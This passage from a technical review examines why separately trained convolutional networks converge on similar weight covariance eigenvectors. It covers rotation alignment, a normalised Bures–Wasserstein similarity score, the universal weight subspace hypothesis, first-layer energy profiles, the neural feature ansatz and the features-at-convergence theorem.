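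*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies the method to small transformers, using a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations from a small number of learned directions. An autoencoder trained on one network failed on networks trained from other random seeds. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of 1,024 sequences, it reconstructed 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance. However, it also reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with matching mean and covariance, so much of the recovery may come from realigning the covariances.

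### Permutations and rotations

A simpler approach would match the neurons of two networks one to one. Reordering a layer's neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, does not change the network's output. In a ReLU network, neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Because of these two symmetries, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) concludes that comparing the activations of two networks requires either an alignment or a statistic that the symmetries do not change.

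Matching by permutation can work from weights alone. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) gives every hidden unit a signature made of its incoming and outgoing weights, then repeatedly matches the units of all networks to an average set of signatures. This needs no data because each network has only one hidden layer, and the inputs and outputs mean the same thing in every network.

Rotations are not symmetries of this kind, because they do not commute with the ReLU. Swapping the two numbers in (3, −1) gives (0, 3) whether the ReLU is applied before or after the swap. With the rotation $A$ from the example, rotating first gives (2.6, 1.8), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying the ReLU first and then rotating gives (1.8, 2.4). A rotation preserves the network's output only between the nonlinearity and the next weights, where $(Aw)\cdot(A\phi) = w\cdot\phi$.

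Guth and colleagues nevertheless prefer rotations, because two networks may have no neurons in common. If neurons are random draws from a continuous distribution, the two networks will have similar populations of neurons, but no permutation will match them exactly. With enough neurons, a permutation could still pair each one with a close match, but in high dimensions the number needed is enormous. They cite a result in which the error after permutation falls more slowly with width when the input has more dimensions. Their own bound for rotations does not depend on the input dimension.

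Rotations have far more freedom, so a good fit is less impressive. A rotation of 512 channels has 130,816 adjustable angles. To rule out overfitting, Guth and colleagues fitted their rotations on training images and measured the remaining error on test images.

### What the convergence theorem assumes and proves

The first theorem of Guth and colleagues concerns a single layer of random neurons. It assumes that the weight vectors are drawn independently from one distribution without extreme tails, that the inputs have a finite average squared length, and that the nonlinearity has bounded slope, as the ReLU does. The kernel is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed limit as the layer widens. Its mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the width.

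The theorem also shows that the activations themselves, once aligned by a suitable rotation, approach a fixed, infinite list of features. This result also assumes that the eigenvalues of the activation covariance fall faster than the inverse of their rank. The guaranteed rate of convergence depends on how much faster they fall. If they fall as the inverse square of the rank, making the layer 64 times wider halves the bound on the error. If they fall barely faster than the inverse of the rank, widening the layer barely improves the bound.

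A second theorem extends the result to deep networks under stronger assumptions. Given the earlier layers, the neurons of each layer must again be independent draws, and their distribution may differ between networks only by the rotation that aligns their inputs. Then the aligned activations of every layer converge as all the layers widen, and so does the network's output. The assumptions hold for the random starting weights, but Guth and colleagues leave open whether they still hold after training.

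They tested this conclusion by training scattering networks with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, over a 64-fold range of widths, and aligning each with a wide reference network. The error fell with width at every layer, even though the activation eigenvalues decay at close to the inverse of their rank, a rate at which the theorem's guarantee is weakest. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the error also fell with width in most layers. In the last few layers, it remained about as large as the activations themselves, so using one aligned network to predict another's activations was no more accurate than predicting zero.

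To compare weight covariances, Guth and colleagues used smaller scattering networks with three hidden layers, because the computation needed for alignment grows with the cube of the width. They averaged the aligned covariances of ten networks at each width and compared this average with that of ten much wider networks. The difference shrank as a power of the width. Training from different seeds therefore led to the same second-order statistics in this setting. The result doesn't show that the full weight distributions agree, or that neurons are independent.

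### The images used for alignment

Finding $A$ requires running both networks on images, so the comparison depends on their representations as well as their weights. The representations determine which weight directions count as the same, although Guth and Ménard present their procedure as comparing weights rather than representations.

The images also limit what alignment can determine. If the two-channel example had only the image with activations (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6), the first column of $A$ would be fixed, but the second could be (−0.8, 0.6) or its negative. In a layer with hundreds of channels, any directions along which the images produce no activation can be matched arbitrarily. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which looks for traces of one network in the activations of another, checked whether this ambiguity affected its findings and found practically no effect. The check matters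 more for networks trained on different image collections, since photographs from one network's collection may barely activate directions that are important in the other. Guth and Ménard do not say which images they used to align such pairs.

A failed alignment can be mistaken for a difference in weights. If the activations of two networks are not related by a rotation, even the best $A$ will distort the comparison in the next layer, whatever that layer has learned. The poor fit in the last layers of ResNet-18 shows that this can happen even between networks that differ only in their seed. Reporting the alignment error next to each similarity score would separate the two causes of a low score, but Guth and Ménard give only the scores.

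Agreement between eigenvectors after alignment might also merely reflect similar activations. Procrustes analysis tends to line up the strongest activation directions of two networks, and Guth and colleagues found that these directions nearly contain the leading weight eigenvectors, especially in early layers. If each network's weights simply follow its own activations, the weight eigenvectors will roughly agree when the activations do. This agreement would be real, but it would add little to the older finding that activations are similar. One could measure this effect by replacing one network's weight covariance with a matrix built only from its activations and computing the similarity again.

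### A similarity score for covariances

Once two covariances are in the same coordinates, one can compare their eigenvectors one by one. But individual eigenvectors are unreliable when their eigenvalues are close. Guth and Ménard therefore also compare the matrices as wholes, after shrinking their eigenvalues to remove noise. They use the Bures–Wasserstein distance, which treats each covariance as a Gaussian cloud of neurons and finds the smallest average squared movement that would turn one cloud into the other:

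$$d^2(C_1,C_2) = \operatorname{tr}C_1 + \operatorname{tr}C_2 - 2\,\big\|C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\big\|_1 .$$

Here $C^{1/2}$ has the same eigenvectors as $C$ and the square roots of its eigenvalues, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the singular values. The last term, divided by the overall size of the matrices, gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\cos\theta(C_1,C_2) = \frac{\big\|C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\big\|_1}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C_1\,\operatorname{tr}C_2}} .$$

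The raw similarity can be high for matrices with little in common. For the two covariances in the example, it is 0.88 before alignment. Rotating $C$ by 90 degrees, which swaps its strong and weak directions, still gives 0.80. Any two matrices that spread their variance over the same space overlap somewhat, and they overlap more when their eigenvalues are more even.

Guth and Ménard correct for this with two reference points. The lower one is the similarity between $C_1$ and a randomly rotated copy of itself, $OC_1O^{\top}$. The upper one allows for the small number of neurons. They draw as many Gaussian weight vectors as the layer has outputs, from a distribution whose covariance is $C_1$ plus the variance of the initial weights. They then estimate and shrink the covariance of this sample to obtain $\widehat C_1$. Let $s_{\text{low}}$ be the similarity of $C_1$ to its rotated copy and $s_{\text{high}}$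 its similarity to $\widehat C_1$. The normalised score is

$$S = \frac{\cos\theta(C_1,C_2)-s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}}} .$$

In the example, a random rotation gives 0.90 on average, so the unaligned pair scores slightly below zero, as it should.

Real networks probably can't reach a score of 1. The upper reference point compares a covariance with one noisy copy of it, whereas comparing two trained networks means comparing two noisy estimates of whatever they share. The score for two networks trained on the same data with different seeds is therefore a better guide to the practical maximum, and Guth and Ménard use it this way.

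### Agreement across seeds, datasets and labels

Guth and Ménard (2023) first reported, in *On the Universality of Neural Codes in Vision*, that networks trained on different image collections have similar weight statistics. The full set of comparisons, published the following year, uses the factorised VGG network, with frozen spatial filters and learned channel mixing, and 32 by 32 images throughout.

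Two networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds had very similar leading channel eigenvectors. Guth and Ménard then trained networks on CIFAR-10, its first five classes alone, CIFAR-100, and two disjoint sets of 100 ImageNet classes. For every pair of these datasets, the two networks had similar eigenvectors over a range of layers, within the ranks that stand out from noise. The similarity declined steadily with depth and gradually disappeared in the deepest layers. Guth and Ménard attribute the decline to the later layers becoming specific to the classes the network has to tell apart.

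The pictures of individual eigenvectors are better at showing whether a similarity is significant than how strong it is. The darkest shade marks any cosine at least five times the level expected of two random directions, which is $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. In this network, a learned matrix with 64 input channels has 640 columns, so the darkest shade begins at a cosine of 0.2. With 512 input channels, it begins at 0.07. Two eigenvectors can therefore be far from identical and still produce a dark cell, so the normalised scores are a safer measure of how much the networks share.

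The training sets differed in size as well as content. Five CIFAR-10 classes have 25,000 training images, far fewer than 100 ImageNet classes. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) derives how closely the hidden activations of two deep linear networks correlate when they are trained on separate samples from the same source, and shows that noise and small samples both reduce the correlation. Some of the differences between pairs of collections may likewise come from the amount of training data.

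Guth and Ménard found the sharpest contrast when they trained networks on ImageNet images with shuffled labels. This time they kept data augmentation and batch normalisation, and quadrupled the training time. Two networks trained on different random labelings had similar channel covariances up to about the fifth layer, but a network trained on random labels and one trained on true labels had a normalised similarity of only about 0.2.

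The true labels thus affect how the network combines its channels, but hardly affect the spatial patterns. Networks that memorise random labels also combine their channels in similar ways, even when the random labels differ. Guth and Ménard suggest that what a network learns may depend only on the amount of label noise. They tested only true labels and fully random ones. Training with a quarter or half of the labels shuffled would show whether the encoding changes gradually or abruptly.

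A similarity of 0.2 could also be partly due to poor alignment. A memorising network may represent the images so differently that no rotation maps its activations onto those of an ordinary classifier, which would make the weight comparison less reliable in every later layer. The early layers give the most reliable comparison, since all the networks apply the same frozen filters to the same pixels, so the first learned layer needs no alignment.

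All these results come from one type of network, one image size and one kind of task. Guth and Ménard did not make the comparison for an ordinary VGG, or for networks that generate images or learn without labels. All the image collections contain small photographs of everyday things, so X-rays or satellite images might not lead to the same channel eigenvectors.

### Whether shared eigenvectors explain transfer learning

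In transfer learning, most layers of a network trained on a large dataset are kept, and only the last few are trained for a new task. Guth and Ménard write that their results explain why this works. Early layers with a common encoding could be reused for any task, and only the later ones would need retraining. The similarity between networks declines with depth, which fits this account well, but they ran no transfer experiment.

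Transfer copies one network's channels, coordinates included, and tests whether they are useful for a new task. It can work even if the two networks would learn different eigenvectors, because a feature may help with a task that would never have produced it. Conversely, two networks could have the same covariance at a layer but differ in the individual neurons that the following layers rely on.

Features learned from a large, varied dataset also tend to help with a small one more than the reverse. In the sketch and pet experiments with depthwise filters, the size of the source dataset mattered more than its subject. The Bures–Wasserstein similarity is symmetric apart from its normalisation, so it cannot predict which of two datasets is the better source. It would be better to measure how much of one network's weight variance lies in the span of another's leading eigenvectors.

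One could test the explanation by freezing a network's layers up to a given depth, training the rest on a second collection, and checking whether the loss of accuracy follows the similarity score from layer to layer. Random labels offer a harder test. If transfer works because of shared eigenvectors, layers trained on one random labeling should be good for learning another and much less good for learning true classes. Guth and Ménard also suggest building the common encoding into a network in advance, which would test the encoding's usefulness without copying any trained neurons.

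### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

In a paper released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Kaushik and colleagues make the much broader claim that networks of the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional set of weight directions in each layer, largely regardless of task, data or starting weights. They stack the weights of many models, find the leading directions of the stack, and project each model onto them. They count the directions as a universal subspace if the projected models still work.

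Most of the models are not convolutional. The collection includes about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models, 50 versions of LLaMA and 500 adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model) for the language model Mistral. For convolutional networks, the main evidence is an experiment with ResNet-50, which exists in two versions.

The first used five networks, one each for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, satellite images and pet breeds. Projecting them onto at most 16 shared directions per layer lowered their average accuracy from 90.9% to 87.6%. The largest loss was on pets, from 93.5% to 83.8%. The December version describes all five as trained from random starting weights, while the October revision describes them as a mix of fine-tuned and newly trained networks. The October description is more plausible, because the small ConvNeXt that learned its filters from pet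 photographs alone, in the work on master key filters, reached 52.4%.

The revision adds nine ResNet-50 networks that started from random weights. Their training sets include scenes, plant and animal species, faces, medical scans and house numbers, as well as ImageNet and CIFAR. Kaushik and colleagues replaced a target network's filters with their projections onto the shared directions, without further training. In a stricter version, they computed those directions without the target. The table gives the average accuracy for five targets, which averaged 81.0% with their original filters.

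| Variance kept | Target included | Target left out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| 70% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 80% | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| 90% | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| 95% | 80.9 | 80.9 |

From 80% upwards, directions from other networks served almost as well as directions that included the target's own. Kaushik and colleagues take this as strong support for their hypothesis, particularly since their own measure of suitability rated nine models as too few for a good estimate. (The measure relies on the power-law exponent of the weight spectrum, whose value as a sign of quality is in dispute.)

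The experiment, however, compares spatial filters rather than channels. For each layer, Kaushik and colleagues split the weight table into its individual spatial filters, flatten each into a row of $k^2$ numbers, and pool the rows from all the networks. The shared directions are therefore the eigenvectors of a pooled spatial covariance. Each projected filter still connects the same two channels of the target network and has its own coefficients. No alignment is necessary because each position in a filter already means the same thing in every network.

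ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3 by 3 spatial filters. At the 60% threshold, Kaushik and colleagues report 1.28 million coefficients for each network, or about one per filter, and at 80% they report 2.10 million, or 1.7 per filter. The networks thus share only a few 3 by 3 patterns per layer, while each has over a million coefficients of its own that set the strength of each pattern for each pair of channels. Slightly more than half of ResNet-50's convolutional weights are in 1 by 1 layers, where each spatial filter is a single number and the method cannot compress anything.

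On this reading, the result extends the recurrence of spatial eigenvectors in VGG-11 to a different architecture and a wider range of images. The close match between the table's two columns is good evidence for this, but ImageNet-1K is part of ImageNet-21K, so leaving out the network trained on ImageNet-1K does not remove that network's training images from the pool.

The shared patterns could still reflect only locality, smoothness and symmetry. In the invented 3 by 3 covariance, which has only these properties, the blob accounts for 69% of the variance and the three leading patterns together for 93%. The natural control for the ResNet-50 experiment would be a basis computed from such a covariance, without any trained network. If it preserved accuracy equally well, the networks would share little more than smooth filters that are strongest in the middle.

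Kaushik and colleagues also tested 20 StyleGAN2 image generators, again treating their filters as spatial vectors. When the target generator was left out and 90% of the variance was kept, the images differed from the originals by about a tenth of the brightness range. Comparing the generators' nine-dimensional directions with those of ResNet-50 would show whether the directions are specific to an architecture, as hypothesized, or common to 3 by 3 filters in general.

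### Shared starting weights and centring

Anonymous commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, raised three objections soon after the paper appeared. They argued that the vision transformers were fine-tuned copies of one base model, that the method could not find agreement between separately trained transformers because it had no step for matching neurons, and that the ResNets agreed because they use small local filters. A forum thread carries little authority, but the method and the coefficient counts support the second and third objections. Kaushik and colleagues introduce the transformers as fine-tuned models, which supports the first, although a figure caption calls them randomly initialised.

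Channel eigenvectors agree more easily across networks fine-tuned from the same base model. These networks keep the base model's channels in their original order, so no alignment is needed, and they also keep most of its weights. *Revisiting the Role of Pretrained Weights in Model Merging* finds that the strongest singular directions of the base weights are essential to merged models' performance across tasks, which suggests that much of what fine-tuned models share was there before fine-tuning.

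Whether the base weights count as a universal subspace depends on centring. Suppose we treat each of 500 fine-tuned models as one long vector, equal to the base model plus a change one tenth as long, and the changes are at right angles to one another and to the base. Without centring, the first principal direction accounts for 99% of the squared weight, although the changes have nothing in common. Subtracting the average model removes the base and leaves about 500 directions, each with 0.2% of the variance.

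Only subtracting the average model, entry by entry, has this effect. Kaushik and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts a single number, the mean over all entries of the stacked weights, which leaves the base model in place. For adapters, they subtract each feature's mean. This problem affects adapters less because they contain only the changes to the base model, but they all attach to the same frozen network and therefore share its coordinates. In the ResNet-50 experiment, centring probably makes little difference, since the mean of so many spatial filters is small.

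When Kaushik and colleagues projected five unseen vision transformers onto 16 directions taken from the other models, the transformers' accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. This is consistent with a common base. If the new models also descend from the same base, those directions need to capture only the base weights and a modest part of each model's change from them.

A better test of the wider claim uses 20 networks that generate three-dimensional shapes, each trained from its own random weights. Here the method works on whole weight matrices, so unmatched neurons should matter. The projected networks produced shapes close to those of the originals. But the directions were always computed from a set of networks that included the target, and Kaushik and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 95% of the variance. Such a basis reproduces most of every network in the set even if no two networks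 share a direction, though it would then need more directions. Leaving the target out, as in the ResNet-50 experiment, would remove this problem.

The theory in the paper has the same problem with coordinates. One result connects the functions that networks compute with their weights, but it treats the networks as small, linear departures from a common reference point. Another gives conditions under which separately trained networks learn nearly the same weight directions in every layer. It assumes that if two networks have similar weight subspaces in one layer, the activations entering the next layer have similar covariances. Swapping two neurons in one network breaks this assumption. The swap does not change the weight subspace of their layer, because $W^{\top}W$ does not depend on the order of the rows of $W$, but it exchanges two rows and two columns of the next activation covariance.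 Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption need not hold for every architecture. For independently trained networks, it could hold only after an alignment like the one Guth and Ménard use. The nine ResNet-50 networks would be good candidates for this alignment, which would be applied to their channels before pooling whole filters.

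## Why training produces these directions

Separately trained networks can agree on their leading eigenvectors only if training pushes their weights in similar directions. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training images. For a layer with input patches $x$ and responses $z = Wx$, one step changes the weights by

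$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\, x^{\top}.$$

The sum runs over images and locations, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\partial\ell/\partial z$ is the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's response. Each filter therefore changes by a weighted sum of input patches. The update adds nothing along a direction that no patch contains, or along one where the error signals cancel out. The competing explanations differ over whether the patches or the error signals do more to determine the leading directions.

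### Patch statistics and the first layer

In the first layer, the patches come straight from the images, so their statistics do not depend on the network. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, describe the patches by their principal components, the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the patch covariance, each with a variance $\nu_i$. In photographs, the components with the largest variance change slowly across the patch, and those with the smallest consist of fine detail. Ordering them by variance is therefore much like ordering them by spatial frequency. Chowers and Weiss measure the strength of the filters along each component:

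$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}}\sum_{o} (w_o\cdot u_i)^2 = u_i^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{joint}}\,u_i .$$

They call the list of $e_i$ the energy profile. The profile is nearly flat for random starting weights, but in trained networks it peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low at both ends. The table gives correlations between profiles, and every comparison involves VGG-11. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

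| Training images | Two seeds | VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | True and random labels | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | −0.18 |

Networks settle on intermediate frequencies even when trained on random labels, and the profile is nearly the same as with true labels. No particular frequency should help a network to memorise random labels, so the profile is hard to explain by the usefulness of intermediate frequencies for recognising objects, even though lighting affects the low frequencies and noise the high ones. Training also reliably produces the profile in deeper networks that can do about as well without it. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, this made almost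 no difference to accuracy or loss, because the later layers compensated.

### A formula for the energy profile

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analyse a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, no nonlinearity, and an output that averages the responses over all filters and locations. Let $a_i$ be the strength of the average filter along component $i$. With a squared loss, and leaving out constants, each step of gradient descent changes it as follows:

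$$a_i \;\leftarrow\; a_i + \eta\,(b_i - \nu_i a_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the correlation between the labels and component $i$. Starting near zero, after $t$ steps this gives

$$a_i = \frac{b_i}{\nu_i}\Big[1-(1-\eta\nu_i)^t\Big].$$

If the labels have nothing to do with any single component, $b_i$ is a chance correlation of the kind that every finite dataset contains. Its typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu_i}$, because a component that varies more also produces larger chance correlations. The energy profile is then

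$$e_i \;\propto\; \frac{1-(1-\eta\nu_i)^t}{\sqrt{\nu_i}},$$

apart from a contribution of the starting weights. The labels have dropped out of the formula, which explains why true and random labels give the same profile. The table shows its values for three components with very different variances, assuming a small learning rate.

| Training time $\eta t$ | Variance 100 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 |
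|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Early in training, the filters are strongest along the components with the most variance. Much later, the order reverses and $e_i$ approaches $1/\sqrt{\nu_i}$, so every component contributes equally to the layer's output (whitening). The peak at intermediate frequencies appears between these two stages. It lies at a variance of about $1.26/(\eta t)$, so it moves towards finer detail as training continues.

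Chowers and Weiss fitted the formula to ordinary nonlinear networks by adjusting only the number of steps. The fitted formula's correlation with the measured profile was 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 0.96 for CelebA and 0.90 for ImageNet, compared with about 0.1 for untrained weights. Trained first layers also partly whiten their input. The correlation between colours ten pixels apart is above 0.5, and learned filters reduce it to about 0.2, while random filters leave it almost unchanged.

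Two further experiments test the cause. In the first, Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their average energy along one component and cut the list into ten equal classes, so that the labels depended on that component. When they used the fifteenth of the 27 components, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels dropped to around zero. In ordinary datasets, the correlation between labels and single components is close to zero, as the derivation requires. In the second experiment, they scaled every patch along one component by a constant. The formula still matched the profile when they gave it the new variance.

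An energy profile gives only the diagonal of the weight covariance in the coordinates of the patch components, so it does not identify the eigenvectors. In the simplified network, every filter receives the same update, so training adds a single direction that mixes all the components. A network with many outputs has many such updates. If the labels are unrelated to the patches, the off-diagonal terms tend to cancel, and the patch components become the eigenvectors. Chowers and Weiss cite earlier work on random labels that proposed this match for the first layer. Even then, the leading weight eigenvector would be a component of intermediate variance rather than the one with the highest variance.

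### Activation components in deeper layers

Chowers and Weiss leave open the question of deeper layers, where the input patches consist of activations with their own principal components. Guth and colleagues tested how well these components predict the weight directions in scattering networks with seven hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the weight covariances from 50 networks and examined the second, fourth and sixth layers. For each layer, they applied their truncation test to the first $r$ directions of three sets: the eigenvectors of the weight covariance, the principal components of the input activations, and random perpendicular directions. They measured accuracy and the share of the weight variance that remained.

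The activation components nearly matched the weight eigenvectors in variance and accuracy, although computing the components requires no labels. The match worsened with depth, so Guth and colleagues conclude that label information matters more in deeper layers. Labels still affect the components indirectly, even in early layers, because the activations come from layers already trained on the task.

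This result concerns subspaces, so the two sets of directions need not match one to one. For example, the first twenty activation components would fully capture the leading weight eigenvector even if it were equal to the twentieth component. The result is therefore compatible with a first layer that favours intermediate variances, provided $r$ is large enough.

Input statistics cannot explain all the directions in deeper layers. Guth and Ménard found very different channel covariances when networks were trained on the same images with true labels and with random labels. The labels must therefore have caused the difference, either directly or by changing the activations of earlier layers.

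### Sensitivity of the output

Beaglehole and colleagues relate the weights to the network's output rather than to its input. Let $h$ be a patch entering a layer and $f$ the output of the whole network. The gradient $\nabla_h f$ points in the direction of change in the patch that would increase the output fastest. Its average outer product over images and locations,

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_h f\,(\nabla_h f)^{\top}\big],$$

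is the average gradient outer product. For a direction $v$ of length one, $v^{\top}Av$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes when the patch moves along $v$. The leading eigenvectors of $A$ are thus the directions to which the output is most sensitive. (For a network with several outputs, one adds up their matrices.)

The Convolutional Neural Feature Ansatz of Beaglehole and colleagues states that, in every convolutional layer of a trained network,

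$$W^{\top}W \propto A .$$

An ansatz is a relation that one assumes and then justifies by how well it works. The left side is the joint covariance up to a constant, so the ansatz implies that the leading eigenvectors of the covariance are the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

Beaglehole and colleagues correlated the entries of $W^{\top}W$ and $A$ in publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and in most cases in other VGG networks and ResNets. The trained weight covariances differed greatly from those of the same networks before training. In smaller networks trained on ten datasets, larger patches slightly weakened the match between the two matrices, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, strengthened it.

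Some of this agreement is built in. The patch affects the output only through $z = Wh$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_h f = W^{\top}\nabla_z f, \qquad A = W^{\top} K\, W, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_z f\,(\nabla_z f)^{\top}\big].$$

If $K$ is a multiple of the identity, the ansatz holds exactly for any weights, including random ones. Large weights along a direction make the output sensitive to that direction, whether or not training made them large. The informative evidence is therefore that untrained ResNets had lower correlations than trained ones. However, the similarity can already be high before training. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) measured a similarity of 0.915 between $W^{\top}W$ and the fifth root of $A$ in a five-layer linear network before training, and 1.000 after it.

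### One step from zero

Beaglehole and colleagues prove the ansatz for a single step of gradient descent. Their theorem assumes a squared loss, a layer whose weights all start at zero, and later layers that output zero when all the responses $z$ are zero. At this starting point, the output must also be equally sensitive to the response at every location. A network with a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh and constant weights in the later layers meets these conditions.

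Since the output is initially zero, the error on each image is just its label $y$. If $g$ is the common sensitivity to the responses, the first step produces

$$W = \eta\, g\, s^{\top}, \qquad s = \sum y\,x,$$

where the sum runs over all images and patches. Every filter is then a multiple of the same vector $s$, the label-weighted sum of the patches, so $W^{\top}W$ is proportional to $ss^{\top}$. The gradient $W^{\top}\nabla_z f$ is also a multiple of $s$, which makes $A$ proportional to $ss^{\top}$ as well.

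The proof covers only the first eigenvector, since both matrices have rank one. Any rank-one $W$ would satisfy the ansatz, however it arose. The vector $s$ is more informative than the proportionality because it combines the two explanations. Its component along $v$ is large if the patches contain much of $v$ and the amount varies with the label. Chowers and Weiss's simplified network takes the same first step, since their $b_i$ is the component of $s$ along $u_i$, up to a constant. They treat this component as a chance correlation, whereas Beaglehole and colleagues put no condition on the labels.

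### Edge detectors from a kernel method

Beaglehole and colleagues used kernel regression to show that gradients can find features without trained filters. Kernel regression learns no filters and predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. They fit such a predictor, computed its average gradient outer product over patches, used this matrix to reweight the patches, and fit the predictor again. After training on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), the matrix's leading eigenvectors resembled edge detectors for both 3 by 3 and 7 by 7 patches. These eigenvectors also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs.

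A deeper version of the method draws random filters from a Gaussian whose covariance is the gradient matrix, passes the images through them, and repeats the procedure on the result. This resembles the Gaussian rainbow model but uses sensitivity in place of the measured weight covariance. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The convolutional network has three layers.

| Training images | Fixed kernel | One reweighted layer | Deep version | Convolutional network |
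|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 81.4 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 29.8 |

The learned directions helped with house numbers but hardly at all on the two CIFAR datasets, so the edge detectors that emerge on CIFAR evidently add little for this kind of predictor. Edge detectors also aren't evidence for one explanation over the other, because patch statistics lead to them too. Running the kernel method with random labels would show whether its edge detectors depend on the task.

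### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample small enough to work through by hand. The target function is $\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants of the plane. Two ReLU neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute it exactly. Each partial derivative is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and both are 1 for a quarter of them, so

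$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight covariance has no leading direction, but the output is three times as sensitive to the sum (1, 1) as to the difference (1, −1), measured by the eigenvalues of $A$. No power of $A$ is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails whichever power is used.

The example also shows a weakness in the usual evidence, the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices, which Beaglehole and colleagues measured in the ImageNet networks. Here the correlation is exactly 1, because dividing each entry of $W^{\top}W$ by four and adding ¼ gives the corresponding entry of $A$, and such changes don't affect Pearson correlation. A correlation above 0.9 therefore does not guarantee that the leading eigenvectors match.

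Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and no connection to the output would make $W^{\top}W$ proportional to $A$ without changing the function the network computes. So the ansatz can hold for one network and fail for another that computes the same function.

Even where the eigenvectors agree, the eigenvalues may not. Tansley and colleagues study linear networks with $L$ layers, $f(x) = W_L\cdots W_1x$, that start out balanced, meaning that $W_lW_l^{\top} = W_{l+1}^{\top}W_{l+1}$ for neighbouring layers. Training in very small steps preserves this balance. With two layers,

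$$A = W_1^{\top}W_2^{\top}W_2W_1 = W_1^{\top}\big(W_1W_1^{\top}\big)W_1 = \big(W_1^{\top}W_1\big)^2,$$

and with $L$ layers the same substitution, repeated, gives $W_1^{\top}W_1 = A^{1/L}$. If the network starts out unbalanced, weight decay makes the discrepancy shrink exponentially with training time.

In the first layer of a balanced linear network with five layers, if the output is 32 times as sensitive to one direction as to another, as measured by the eigenvalues of $A$, the weight variance is only twice as large. The exponent relating weight variance to sensitivity depends on the number of layers from the given layer to the output, and rises to 1 in the last layer. Beaglehole and colleagues use an exponent of 1 throughout. If nonlinear networks behave at all similarly, the weight covariance eigenvalues in early layers differ less than the sensitivities do, and comparing eigenvalues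 between layers is misleading.

Sensitivity to small changes is also an imperfect measure of influence. Tansley and colleagues give the example of $x_2 + \tfrac1n\cos(n^2x_1)$, which almost equals $x_2$ when $n$ is large. The cosine term has a height of only $1/n$ but slopes of up to $n$, so it dominates the average gradient outer product. A network that outputs $x_2$ fits the function almost perfectly but has a completely different $A$.

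### The balance at convergence

In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues replace the ansatz with a relation that follows from the training procedure. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, which adds $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|W\|^2$ to the loss, where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. When training has converged, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero. Multiplying this condition by $W^{\top}$ and applying the chain rule gives the theorem:

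$$\begin{aligned}
0 &= \kappa W + \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,h^{\top}\Big],\\
0 &= \kappa W^{\top}W + \mathbb{E}\Big[W^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,h^{\top}\Big],\\
W^{\top}W &= -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_h \ell\; h^{\top}\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training images. In a convolutional layer, one also sums over locations. Along a single direction $v$, the theorem becomes

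$$v^{\top}W^{\top}W\,v = -\frac1\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_h\ell\cdot v)\,(h\cdot v)\big].$$

The first factor measures how the loss responds to a change along $v$, and the second measures how much of $v$ the input contains. The weights are strong along $v$ if amplifying the input's existing component along $v$ would reduce the loss. The resulting gradient offsets the weight decay and maintains the weights.

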